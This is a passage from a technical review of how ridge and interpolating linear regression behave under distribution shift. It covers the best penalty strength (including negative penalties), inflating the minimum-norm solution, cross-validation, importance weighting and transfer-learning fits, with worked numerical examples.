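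One shift counts as harder than another if its total test variance is at least as large and it puts relatively more of that variance into directions where the training inputs varied little. For ridgeless models with p above n, adding features provably never increases the error on shifted data, and never widens the gap in error between a harder shift and an easier one. As features are added, the error on shifted data is an exact linear function of the error on unshifted data, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones.

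Published results for image classifiers look similar. Tripuraneni and colleagues plot the accuracy of many models on altered versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against their accuracy on the original. The slope is 1.37 for photographs with a greyscale corruption and 0.95 for an easier set whose labels human annotators largely agreed on.

Their results compare larger and smaller interpolating models under the same shift. The two-group example gives a similar answer. Suppose an analyst includes all 5 strong features but only some of the weak ones, which each have training variance 0.001. As before, only the strong features carry signal, with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

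| Weak features in the model | Excess risk, inputs unchanged | Excess risk, weak variances 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 45 | 0.26 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

With 45 weak features, the model is ordinary least squares with 50 features. It has no hidden penalty, so every fᵢ is 1 and the ratio of test to training variance counts in full. In the larger models, the hidden penalty keeps the weak coefficients small, and its effect strengthens as the number of features grows. The damage from the shift therefore falls from about 23 in the second row to 0.05 in the last. Yet a model without any weak features does best, with or without a shift, as Tang and colleagues find for principal component regression. So overparametrisation protects against noise in the weak directions compared with a smaller model that includes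 some of them, but not compared with a model that omits them all.

The assumptions about features also differ. In the table, each added feature is a new weak direction that increases μ and shrinks the strong coefficients, so the last model misses about a quarter of the signal. The random-feature model instead adds transforms of the same d inputs, and Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that this never increases the bias, the part of the error that comes from missed signal.

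They also assume that the true coefficients are drawn at random and are equally large on average in strong and weak directions. A hard shift therefore gives more weight to the poorly learned part of the signal, as well as changing the effect of the noise. In Tang and colleagues' examples, the weak directions carry little or no signal, so a model loses little by leaving them out.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the training and test inputs have the same total variance. The hundredfold rise violates it by raising the total from 15 to 1,005. If the total had to stay at 15, the weak directions' share of the noise term would rise only from 0.0096σ² to 0.0144σ², even if they received all the variance. Tripuraneni and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that inputs are commonly standardised. This works if the analyst rescales the test inputs by their own variance. If the analyst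 reuses the scaling constants from the training data, as is common for a deployed model, standardising does not remove a rise in total variance, and the rise affects the predictions.

Tripuraneni and colleagues show that some of their other conditions are also necessary. Their proof that harder shifts raise the total error requires the label noise to be below a threshold that depends on the nonlinear function, about 0.36 in their example. With a noise variance of 4, the error rose as the shift became easier. If even one direction breaks the ranking of variance ratios, the size of the model can determine which of two shifts is worse. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) has since provided exact formulas for random-feature models trained by gradient descent and tested under covariate shift. These formulas make it possible to calculate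 the effect of a given shift directly, without relying on a ranking.

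## How penalty strength trades fit against stability

A positive ridge penalty gives up the exact fit to make the coefficient vector shorter and the predictions more stable. For large n and p, the average squared error on the training data is (λ/μ)² times the average squared error on new data from the same source. The training error is therefore zero at λ = 0 and rises towards the variance of the outcome as the penalty grows. The best penalty depends on how the data change after training. It rises if the effects weaken or rotate, or if the inputs start to vary more in directions where they varied little in training. It falls, and can become negative, if the effects grow stronger.

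### The best penalty when nothing changes

With equal-variance features and unchanged coefficients, excess risk is lowest at

λ* = cσ²/‖β‖².

The best penalty is larger when there is more noise or there are more features, and smaller when the signal is stronger. In the earlier examples, where c = 2, σ² = 0.25 and ‖β‖² = 1, it is 0.5. Dobriban and Wager proved in 2018 that the same formula holds for unequal variances if the true coefficients are random, with the same variance in every direction.

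Timmermans and Alvarez derive a condition that doesn't need random coefficients, for errors at the training inputs. On the scale used here, it reads

λ = (σ²/n) / (weighted average of (v'β)²),

where the average runs over the directions v in which the training inputs vary, with weights s²/(s + λ)³. If every squared coefficient equals ‖β‖²/p, the condition reduces to cσ²/‖β‖². Otherwise the answer depends on where the signal lies. The weight is largest for directions with s = 2λ, so signal there does most to lower the best penalty. Because λ appears on both sides, Timmermans and Alvarez solve the equation by repeated substitution, which they prove converges when the noise is small enough.

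The right-hand side is always positive, so some positive penalty is always best at the training inputs, because an exact fit reproduces all the training noise there. At new inputs the noise partly cancels, and the best penalty can be zero or negative.

### Weaker alignment calls for a larger penalty

Under regression shift, the best penalty depends on the alignment ⟨β, β₀⟩. Call it κ (the letter stood for a share of the signal in the discussion of double descent). With equal-variance normal features, ridge regression has an average excess risk of

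‖β₀‖² + average of {[‖β‖²s² + cσ²s]/(s + λ)² − 2κs/(s + λ)},

where the average runs over all p eigenvalues s of X'X/n. The part with ‖β‖² and σ² is the prediction variance, and κs/(s + λ) is the covariance between predictions and new outcomes. Differentiating with respect to λ and collecting terms shows that the slope of the risk has the same sign as

average of [(κ − ‖β‖²)s² + (κλ − cσ²)s]/(s + λ)³.

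If nothing changes, κ equals ‖β‖² and the first term vanishes. The slope is then negative below λ = cσ²/‖β‖² and positive above it, which proves the formula for this case.

If κ is positive but smaller than ‖β‖², the first term is negative. At λ = cσ²/κ the second term is zero, so the risk is still falling and the best penalty must be larger. If κ is zero or negative, both terms are negative at every λ and the best penalty is infinite, which means predicting zero. If κ exceeds ‖β‖², because the old effects have grown stronger, the best penalty is below cσ²/κ.

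For c = 2, σ² = 0.25 and unit-length β and β₀, the risk formula gives the following values. The last three columns show excess risk on the changed data.

| Penalty λ | Training error | Volatility | Alignment 1 | Alignment 0.5 | Alignment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Infinite | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

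A penalty of 0.5, the best for unchanged data, reduces error by 0.11 if nothing changes, by 0.25 at an alignment of 0.5 and by 0.39 at an alignment of zero. Tuning the penalty on old data therefore gives some protection against a change, even if the analyst did not anticipate it. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 3 increases error by 0.10 if the relationship stays the same, but reduces it by 0.08 at an alignment of 0.5 and by 0.27 at an alignment of zero.

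The best penalty rises steeply as alignment falls. It is about 1.1 at an alignment of 0.75, 2.9 at 0.5 and 9.6 at 0.25, with excess risks of 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98. It depends only on the alignment, not on the length of β₀, so it is the same for halving every coefficient as for a rotation by 60 degrees.

A well-chosen penalty also widens the range of changes under which the old data are useful. At c = 2, the minimum-norm solution beats the zero predictor only if the alignment exceeds 0.75. Ridge regression with the best penalty beats the zero predictor at any positive alignment, because with heavy shrinkage the prediction's covariance with the outcome lowers risk more than its variance raises it. The improvement is small at low alignments. At 0.25, excess risk is only 2% below the zero predictor's.

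In this setting, most of the benefit comes from making the predictions smaller, which doesn't require ridge regression. An analyst could instead multiply the minimum-norm solution by a constant. At an alignment of 0.5, the best constant is one third, which gives an excess risk of 0.917, compared with 0.916 for the best ridge penalty.

### More data, and gradual drift

Nguyen and colleagues found that more training data can make predictions worse when the penalty is the best one for unchanged data. In 2024, Patil and colleagues proved that with the best penalty for the changed data, the risk never rises as p/n falls, under any combination of covariate shift and regression shift.

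At an alignment of 0.25, using the best penalties for the new relationship lowers the excess risk from 1.18 to 0.98 for c = 2, and from 1.50 to 0.94 with unlimited data. With unlimited data, the best penalty is still 3, even though the training data determine β exactly. The penalty then serves only to keep the model from relying too much on an outdated relationship. Choosing it requires knowing the alignment, which an analyst who has only old data can't calculate.

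Both results concern a single abrupt change. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) models coefficients that move a little each period, so older observations follow increasingly outdated relationships. Ridge regression multiplies both the coefficients and their drift along each input direction by s/(s + λ). A penalty therefore suppresses drift in low-variance directions but leaves most of it in high-variance directions.

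The analyst then has to choose the number of past periods, h, as well as the penalty. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more outdated data. If the drift that passes through the filter is unrelated to the signal that the penalty removes, the best window satisfies

h²(h + 1) = 2V/Q,

where V measures the noise in the fit and Q the drift that passes through the filter. If V is 500 times Q, the best window is just under 10 periods. For long windows, h grows only as the cube root of V/Q, so the noise must be eight times as large to justify a window twice as long. Penalty and window also interact. If most of the drift is in low-variance directions, a higher penalty reduces Q proportionally more than V, which makes it worthwhile to keep older data.

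### Covariate shift in the weak directions

The earlier calculations for the two-group example, with 5 strong and 10,000 weak directions, had no penalty. With ‖β‖² = 1 and a higher noise variance, σ² = 1, the risk formula gives these values:

| Penalty λ | Training error | Excess risk, inputs unchanged | Excess risk, weak variances 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
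| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Without a shift, increasing the penalty from zero hardly changes the error at first. The best penalty is about 0.02, which lowers the error by only about 0.001 compared with the minimum-norm solution. With the shift, the minimum-norm solution does slightly worse than always predicting zero, while a penalty of about 0.3 removes more than four-fifths of the error.

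The penalty works so well here because it reduces the noise in the weak coefficients much more than it shrinks the strong coefficients. As λ rises from 0 to 0.3, the hidden penalty μ rises from 0.10 to 0.41, and the fraction kept of each strong coefficient falls from 91% to 71%. The noise in the weak coefficients falls by a factor of about 16, because the fraction kept in a weak direction is roughly s/μ and the noise scales with the square of that fraction. Beyond λ = 0.3, little of that noise remains, and the missed signal grows faster than the noise term shrinks.

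Multiplying the minimum-norm solution by a constant is a poor substitute in this case. The best constant, about 0.49, lowers the shifted error only from 1.02 to 0.55, because it shrinks the useful coefficients as much as the useless ones. It matters here which coefficients shrink, unlike under regression shift with equal variances, where the overall amount of shrinkage is nearly all that matters.

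The best penalty changes in this example because the signal occupies only a few directions. Patil and colleagues show that if the coefficients are instead random and equally variable in all directions, the best penalty under covariate shift remains cσ²/‖β‖², whatever the test covariance. If the coefficients and the noise are also normal, this is because ridge regression with that penalty gives the mean of β conditional on the training data, which minimises expected squared error for any test covariance. An analyst who believes in such a signal can tune the penalty on old data without adjusting for the shift.

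Under that belief, however, the formula would give a penalty of about 100 in the two-group example, where c is about 100, and the solution would keep only about 1% of each strong coefficient. Patil and colleagues themselves note that random signals of this kind are generally unrealistic.

Small penalties can also hurt when the data shift repeatedly. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025) studies a ridge model trained on a series of tasks whose input covariance changes between tasks. With well-tuned penalties, the average risk falls steadily as tasks accumulate if the changes are random. If the changes follow an increasing trend, the risk first rises, then falls as the model learns the trend. Penalties that are too small raise the average risk and delay the benefit of earlier tasks to later ones.

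### How a negative penalty works

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez reported in 2020 that the best ridge penalty for some real high-dimensional datasets was negative. A negative penalty rewards long coefficient vectors. This can help even when the model can already fit all the training data, because a negative λ undoes part of the hidden penalty, which can be too strong. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) treats negative regularisation as a correction for over-shrinkage.

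The ridge formula still applies with a negative penalty, with s/(s + λ) now above one. In the example with the single observation (1, 2) and outcome 5, the only direction with data has s = 5. A penalty of −1 multiplies the minimum-norm solution by 5/4, which gives coefficients of (1.25, 2.5) and a fitted value of 6.25. So a negative penalty does not interpolate either, because its predictions overshoot the training outcomes, while those of a positive penalty fall short.

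The penalty can't be too negative. As λ approaches −5 in this example, the denominator approaches zero and the coefficients grow without limit. In general, −λ must stay below the smallest eigenvalue of XX'/n. For equal variances and large n and p, the lower bound on λ is −(√c − 1)², or about −0.17 at c = 2.

In the two-group example with σ² = 0.25, as in the previous section, the hidden penalty of about 0.1 is slightly too large. The best penalty for unchanged inputs is about −0.02, which lowers the excess risk from 0.0225 to 0.0213. But if the variance in the weak directions then rises a hundredfold, the same penalty raises the excess risk from 0.27 to 0.41, because it also enlarges the noise in the weak coefficients. The best penalty after the shift is about 0.17, which gives an excess risk of 0.10, so an analyst who tuned the penalty on the old data would have chosen the wrong sign.

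### The sign of the best penalty without a shift

The sign of the best penalty depends on how much of the signal lies in high-variance directions and how much noise there is. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) gives conditions for the sign when p exceeds n. For noiseless data, the best penalty is negative if directions with more variance always have larger coefficients.

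Patil and colleagues replaced this with a weaker condition in 2024, one that also allows for noise. Let uᵢ = μ/(sᵢ + μ) be the share of the coefficient that the solution misses in direction i. For c above 1, the best penalty is negative if

[Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ²βᵢ² + σ²]/[Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ³βᵢ² + σ²] > [Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ²]/[Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ³]

for every μ above its value at λ = 0. The ratio on the right describes the inputs alone. The ratio on the left gives each direction extra weight according to its signal, and it is large if the signal lies where the solution misses little. Noise pulls the left-hand ratio towards one and so makes a negative penalty less likely to be best. In the two-group example with ‖β‖² = 1, a negative penalty helps only if σ² is below about 0.58.

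With equal variances, the condition never holds, which agrees with the formula cσ²/‖β‖². Patil and colleagues show that it can hold even when the signal is split equally between the highest-variance and lowest-variance directions, with σ² = 0.01. For c below 1, the best penalty is never negative if the data do not change.

### Shifts that favour a negative penalty

Under covariate shift, the best penalty can be negative even if the training inputs vary equally in all directions. Patil and colleagues prove this for c above 1 when the test inputs vary enough along the signal. In the notation used here, with s̄₀ as the average test variance over all directions, their condition is

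β'Σ₀β > s̄₀[‖β‖² + (c/(c − 1))³σ²].

The left-hand side is the variance of the true expected outcome on the test data. As it grows, the same amount of missed signal adds more error, while the error from noise depends on the test inputs only through their average variance s̄₀. For c = 2, ‖β‖² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and s̄₀ = 1, the variance of the test inputs along β must be more than three times the average to satisfy the condition. This is a fairly specific change, since β is only one direction among p.

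In their simulated example, c is 1.5, the noise variance σ² is 0.01 and the features become correlated after training. The left-hand side is then about 0.83 and the right-hand side 0.77, so the condition holds narrowly. It would fail if σ² were 0.013.

Two other results in the same theorem limit when covariate shift can favour a negative penalty. The best penalty is never negative if c is below 1, however the inputs change. It is also never negative if c is above 1 and the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction, whatever the training covariance. In this second case, the excess risk equals the squared length of the coefficient error, so noise in the weak directions counts in full.

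Regression shift can make the best penalty negative on both sides of the interpolation threshold. For c below 1 and vanishing noise, Patil and colleagues require that

Σᵢ fᵢ²βᵢ(β₀ᵢ − βᵢ) > 0

for every μ from zero upwards, where fᵢ = 1 − uᵢ is the kept fraction. This holds if, for example, all effects grow in proportion. Predictions based on the old effects are then too small, and a negative penalty enlarges them. For c above 1, the theorem requires the alignment condition for unchanged data as well.

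With equal variances, the slope formula from the start of this section shows how much growth noisy data require. At λ = 0, the slope is positive, so that a negative penalty does better, if

- κ − ‖β‖² > σ²c/(1 − c)² for c below 1
- κ − ‖β‖² > σ²c²/(c − 1)² for c above 1.

For ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a negative penalty helps only if effects grow by more than 50% at c = 0.5, 100% at c = 2 and 31% at c = 10. Near p = n, the required growth becomes very large, because a negative penalty would magnify noise that is already high.

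The gain can be small even when the condition holds. If all effects triple at c = 2, the best penalty is about −0.08, and it reduces the excess risk from 6.75 to 6.70, compared with 9 for the zero predictor. Most of the remaining error comes from directions that the training data do not cover, and no choice of λ can recover the coefficients there.

### Handwritten digits

Patil and colleagues also looked for negative penalties in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a model with an unpenalised intercept on 64 images, using 1,000 random Fourier features and treating the digit's value, from 0 to 9, as the outcome. To create a shift, they removed some digits from the 10,000 test images but not from the training images. They averaged the test error over 100 random training samples. The table gives the best penalties from the published version of their paper. The last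 column is a calculation that assumes all ten digits are equally common.

| Digits removed from the test images | Best penalty | Average squared distance of remaining digits from 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 9.14 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 | 10.54 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 | 10.25 |

The best penalty falls as the first three digits are removed, then jumps to its highest value when the ones are removed too. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the ones reduces the alignment between the signal and the test inputs. They also find that, of the removed digits, ones have the lowest test error relative to that of a model trained on the same digit alone.

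Judging by the last column, most of the pattern seems to arise because shrinkage pulls every prediction towards the intercept, which is close to the average digit, 4.5. Removing 4, 3 and 2, which are near or fairly near that average, leaves more extreme outcomes, so shrinkage harms predictions more. Ones are far from the average, and the model predicts them comparatively well, so they benefit from weak shrinkage. When they are removed, a larger penalty does better again.

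Removing digits changes both the inputs and the best linear approximation to the outcome, so the experiment combines covariate shift and regression shift. It confirms on real images that a change in the test data can flip the sign of the best penalty. It doesn't support a general rule that larger shifts require smaller penalties, since the best penalty is largest for the most severe shift in the table.

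Most software does not search below zero when it tunes a ridge penalty. Averaging minimum-norm fits to many random subsamples can reproduce the effect of a positive penalty but not a negative one. Patil and colleagues prove that such averaging always adds shrinkage.

### Inflating the minimum-norm solution

A more direct way to undo excess shrinkage is to multiply the minimum-norm solution by a constant above one. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, calls this inflation and studies when it lowers the excess risk. With β̂ as the minimum-norm solution and no change in the data, the best multiplier is

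average of β̂'Σβ / average of β̂'Σβ̂,

the covariance between predictions and outcomes divided by the variance of the predictions. With equal variances, it is exactly one without noise and below one with noise, so inflation can't help. Freeman proves that it does help for normally distributed inputs with p/n growing without limit, if the signal is concentrated in high-variance directions strongly enough to outweigh the noise. His first theorem also requires that no single direction dominates: the largest variance can be at most 1/32 of the total variance divided by n.

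The theorem does not cover the two-group example, because the example's strong directions have far too much variance, but the risk formula shows the same effect. With σ² = 0.25 and unchanged inputs, the best multiplier, 1.09, lowers the excess risk from 0.0225 to 0.0164. The best negative penalty reached only 0.0213. Freeman explains that inflation enlarges all coefficients by the same factor, whereas a negative penalty enlarges those in the low-variance directions of the training data the most, and these contain mainly noise.

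This weakness of negative penalties can be severe. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) compares several methods on data with one strong signal direction and many weak ones. Non-negative penalties leave an error that does not vanish. The best negative penalty leaves an error at least of the order of the square root of the ratio of weak to strong variance. A modified form of gradient descent, stopped at the right time, reaches an error of the order of the ratio itself. If the weak variance is 1/10,000 of the strong one, these orders are 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants. The modified method does better because it can enlarge the estimate along the strong direction without also enlarging it along the weak ones.

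Inflation can be very large when data are scarce. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) considers noiseless data in which one strong direction, with variance γ, determines the outcome, and d weak directions have variance 1. To keep the algebra simple, it assumes that every training outcome is 1 and that the weak parts of the training inputs are perpendicular and equal in length. The minimum-norm solution then predicts well only once the number of training examples, n, is much larger than d/γ, whereas the best combination of the training inputs does so once n is much larger than d/γ².

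With γ = 100 and d = 50,000, these two thresholds are 500 and 5. If there are 15 observations, the minimum-norm solution keeps 3% of the strong coefficient and has 94% of the zero predictor's error. Multiplying the solution by 25.75 reduces its error to 25% of the zero predictor's. The inflated model predicts 25.75 for every training observation, although every training outcome is 1. Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting, meaning that the model predicts new data well but fits its own training data far worse than the zero predictor does. An analyst who judged the model by its training error would probably discard it. Ranade and Sahai also show that gradient descent can reach such solutions if it uses each observation only once and takes large steps.

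Both examples assume that the weak directions vary as little in the test data as they did in training. In Ranade and Sahai's setting, if the test variances in the weak directions were ten times as large, the inflated model's error would rise from 0.25 to 1.94 times that of the zero predictor, while the minimum-norm solution's error would stay at about 0.94 times. They also find that the part of the solution that causes the poor training fit makes it sensitive to small adversarial changes in the inputs.

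The reversal also occurs in the two-group example. After the hundredfold rise in the weak variances, the multiplier of 1.09 raises the excess risk from 0.27 to 0.31, and the best multiplier drops to 0.84. The same minimum-norm solution is too small for the old inputs and too large for the new ones, and an analyst cannot determine from the training data alone which inputs to expect.

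## Choosing a penalty before the change is known

Analysts usually choose a ridge penalty by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine of them at each candidate penalty, and measure the squared error on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then take the penalty with the lowest average error. The held-out observations come from the same distribution as the rest, so the average estimates the error on unchanged data. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but does not make it account for a later change in the data.

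Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) found that carefully tuned standard training matched most methods designed for changed data when all methods were tuned the same way.

### How cross-validation picks a costly penalty

In the two-group example, with 5 strong and 10,000 weak directions and σ² = 1, the average held-out error is about 1.06 without a penalty, 1.07 at λ = 0.1 and 1.11 at λ = 0.3. These figures add the noise variance to the excess risks in the previous section and ignore the small effect of fitting to 90 observations instead of 100. An analyst who relies on them chooses a penalty close to zero. If the weak variances then rise a hundredfold, the error is 2.02 without a penalty and 1.18 at λ = 0.3.

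The weak coefficients that cause harm after the data change add only about 0.01 to the held-out errors beforehand, too little to reveal the problem. With 100 observations, one could still choose a larger penalty by chance, since the standard error of the difference in held-out error between λ = 0 and λ = 0.3 is roughly as large as the difference itself.

Cross-validation can also choose too large a penalty. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, simulates 250 noisy observations of a smooth curve with a single input between 0 and 1. Five-sixths of the training inputs lie in the lower half of the range, and five-sixths of the test inputs lie in the upper half. Kernel ridge regression, which applies a ridge penalty to the features behind a kernel, has these excess risks:

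| Penalty | Training distribution | Test distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

Cross-validation would tend to choose the middle penalty, which has about 40% more excess risk on the test data than the smallest one. The figures imply that the middle penalty does better in the lower half of the range (0.010 against 0.022) and worse in the upper half (0.027 against 0.016). The upper half has few observations, so the same penalty flattens the curve too much there.

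*On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) argues that the best penalties for the old and new data differ more as the two distributions become less alike. This is reasonable to expect, but there are exceptions.

### When tuning on old data is enough

The clearest exception, described in the previous section, is a signal spread evenly over all directions. In that case, the best penalty is the same whatever the test covariance. Patil and colleagues show that this holds at finite n and p as well as in the large-sample limit, so ordinary cross-validation on the old data is enough to choose the penalty.

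The condition is very restrictive. In the two-group example, an evenly spread signal would have 99.95% of its squared coefficient length in the weak directions, because there are so many of them. Those directions would account for two-thirds of the variance that the features explain, but with the example's actual signal they account for none. The result also applies to an average over many possible coefficient vectors, so the best penalty for any one vector can differ. And it requires the coefficients to stay the same after training. For other signals, Patil and colleagues say that tuning from data is less straightforward, and they offer no method.

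A milder condition is enough for models built by adding features one at a time. *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (2025) studies how to decide when to stop adding them. The ordinary stopping rule still works if the full linear model is correct and the inputs change only moderately, but if the model is wrong, the rule has to take the new inputs into account.

### Inputs from the new distribution

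An analyst can often observe new inputs long before their outcomes. For example, a bank has applications from new customers years before it knows who has repaid.

The analyst can use such inputs to reweight the validation errors, multiplying each held-out squared error by w(x), the density of x in the test data divided by its density in the training data. If the relationship between x and the response has not changed, the average weighted error over training data equals the average unweighted error over test data. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed this importance-weighted cross-validation in 2007, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as a remedy for the bias of ordinary cross-validation.

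In Wang's example, the weights are 0.2 in the lower half and 5 in the upper half, so about 42 of the 250 observations count 25 times as much as the others. The weighted average is then about as noisy as an ordinary average over 60 observations, which is a tolerable loss.

In high dimensions the loss can be total. Suppose the inputs in the two-group example are normally distributed and the analyst knows both densities exactly. After the hundredfold rise, the log weight averages about −18,000 over training inputs, with a standard deviation of 70. No training input resembles a test input, and rescaling the weights still leaves practically all the weight on one of the 100 observations. If the weak variances rose by only 10%, the largest weight would still typically be about ten times the second largest. In practice the analyst must also estimate the density ratio, which Wang describes as notoriously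 hard in high dimensions.

Moderate weights can cause problems too. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) shows that the weighted error can have a skewed distribution in small samples. Most samples contain few of the rare observations with large weights, so the estimate is usually somewhat too low and occasionally far too high. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variance with a control variate, a correction based on a quantity whose true average is known, such as the weights, which average one. This led to better choices of tuning parameters than plain reweighting, but it cannot help if no training input resembles the test inputs.

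Wang's method chooses a penalty without using density ratios. The analyst splits the labelled data in half and fits candidate models with different penalties to one half. The analyst then fits another model, with a very small penalty, to the other half and uses it to fill in the missing outcomes for the new inputs. The chosen candidate is the one whose predictions on the new inputs are closest to the filled-in outcomes.

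The fill-in model can predict poorly and still be useful for scoring candidates. Its noise is independent of the candidates, so on average it adds the same amount to every candidate's score. Shrinkage in the fill-in model is more harmful because it favours candidates that shrink in the same way, so the fill-in model's penalty should be small.

In the two-group example, a poor fill-in model can still lead to a nearly optimal penalty. Suppose the analyst has 200 labelled observations and many new inputs, and uses the ridgeless fit to half of the observations as the fill-in model. After the hundredfold rise, that fit has an excess risk of 1.02, worse than predicting zero. According to the risk formula, the average score is lowest at a penalty of about 0.4, where the candidates' excess risk is 0.18, practically the minimum.

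The method assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, since all the filled-in outcomes come from old data. It also can't detect signal that the fill-in model misses. A ridgeless fill-in model, for example, loses nearly all the signal in weak directions, so the filled-in outcomes contain no evidence against candidates that lose it too.

### The distribution of new outcomes

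Sometimes the analyst also knows how outcomes are distributed in the new population, for example from a census or a disease registry, but not which outcome belongs to which input. Hou and Zheng (2026) use this information in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*. Their least computationally intensive estimator fits ordinary least squares to the old data, then shifts and rescales the predictions so that their mean equals the new outcomes' mean and their variance equals the new outcomes' variance minus the noise variance.

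With d uncorrelated features of variance 1, no shift and many observations, the squared coefficient error is dσ²/n for least squares and

[d − 1 + σ²/(2‖β‖²)] · σ²/n

for the rescaled fit. Rescaling therefore helps only if σ² is below 2‖β‖². In their simulations with three features and ‖β‖² of about 3, it lowers the error by 28% at σ² = 1 and raises it by a third at σ² = 12. The gain is at most σ²/n however many features there are, because the variance of the outcomes is a single number and can correct only the overall scale. With hundreds of features it is negligible.

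Hou and Zheng's theory covers models with fewer features than observations, but one can try the same rescaling on a minimum-norm solution. In the two-group example with σ² = 1, the predictions have a variance of about 1.83 after the shift, while the signal has a variance of 1. Multiplying the predictions by 1/√1.83, or 0.74, lowers the excess risk from 1.02 to 0.66, which is still far above the 0.18 obtained with a penalty of 0.3.

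Even this rescaling requires an outside estimate of the noise. Hou and Zheng estimate σ² from the training residuals, which are all zero in an interpolating fit. An analyst who took the noise to be zero would multiply the predictions by 1.05 and make them worse. If the relationship has changed, rescaling can still correct the spread of the predictions but not their direction.

### A few labelled cases from the new distribution

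Labelled observations from the new distribution are more useful than any of this, and the simplest way to use them is as a validation set. Simulations in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (2021) used 200 such observations only for tuning.

Far fewer labelled observations can be enough to avoid the worst penalties. In the two-group example after the shift, by a rough calculation, about 25 would separate λ = 0 from λ = 0.3 by two standard errors. Separating 0.3 from 0.5 would take many more, but the error is nearly flat between them, so the choice hardly matters. Unlike reweighting, choosing the penalty with labelled observations also works if the relationship between inputs and response has changed, although no penalty will make a badly outdated fit accurate.

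The analyst could instead fit the model to the old and new data together. As Song and colleagues showed for the pooled minimum-norm solution, the difference between old and new coefficients then acts like noise. Sur (2025), in *Data Integration*, gives the exact conditions under which pooling hurts when all variances are equal. With n₁ old and n₂ new observations and n = n₁ + n₂ below p, pooling is worse than using the new data alone, whatever the size of the change, if

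‖β₀‖²/σ² ≤ p²/[(p − n)(p − n₂)].

If the signal is stronger than this, pooling hurts when the change is large enough:

‖β − β₀‖²/‖β₀‖² ≥ (p − n)/(p − n₁) − [p²/((p − n₁)(p − n₂))] · σ²/‖β₀‖².

In the earlier example with p = 600, 300 old observations and 100 new ones, pooling hurts even without noise once the squared length of the change in coefficients reaches two-thirds of the squared length of the new coefficient vector. If the old and new vectors have equal length, this happens when their alignment falls to 0.67.

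*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* proposes a two-step fit that tolerates larger changes. The analyst first computes the minimum-norm solution for the old data. Then, of all coefficient vectors that fit the new data exactly, the analyst takes the one closest to that old solution. The result is

β̂ = (minimum-norm fit to new data) + (I − P₀)(minimum-norm fit to old data),

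where P₀ projects onto the directions that the new observations span. The new data alone determine the coefficients in those directions. In all others, where a fit to the new data would set the coefficients to zero, the old solution supplies them.

For the same example with σ² = 0.1 and coefficient vectors of length 1, the excess risks are:

| Alignment | New data only | Pooled fit | Two-step fit |
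|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.02 |

The two-step fit beats a fit to the new data alone if (‖β₀‖² − ‖β − β₀‖²)/σ² exceeds p/(p − n₁ − 1). For large samples, the old fit by itself beats the zero predictor under the same condition, because the two-step fit uses the old solution only to replace coefficients of zero.

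More old data help only up to a point, because the old fit absorbs more noise as n₁ approaches p. At an alignment of 0.8, the best number of old observations is about 354, so an analyst with 500 would do better to discard some. Both methods therefore require estimates of the noise and the size of the change, which a small new sample may not provide precisely.

### How much history to use

When a relationship drifts gradually, the data do not divide cleanly into old and new, so the analyst must decide how many past periods to include. The window rule in the previous section, which balances noise against outdated data, comes from an error formula for ridge regression in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*.

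Suppose the coefficients j periods ago were β₀ − jδ, where β₀ are today's coefficients and δ is the drift per period. With one observation per period and a window of h periods, the average age of the data is (h + 1)/2. The excess error, measured at the training inputs, is then

B + (h + 1)J + (h + 1)²Q/4 + V/h.

B is the error from the signal that the penalty removes. Q is again the drift that passes through the ridge filter, and V is σ² times the sum of the squared filter values, adjusted for dependence between errors. J is the product of the removed signal and the remaining drift. When effects have been growing, old data and shrinkage both make the predictions too small, so J is positive and the best window is shorter. When effects have been fading, the two errors partly offset each other, so a longer window is better.

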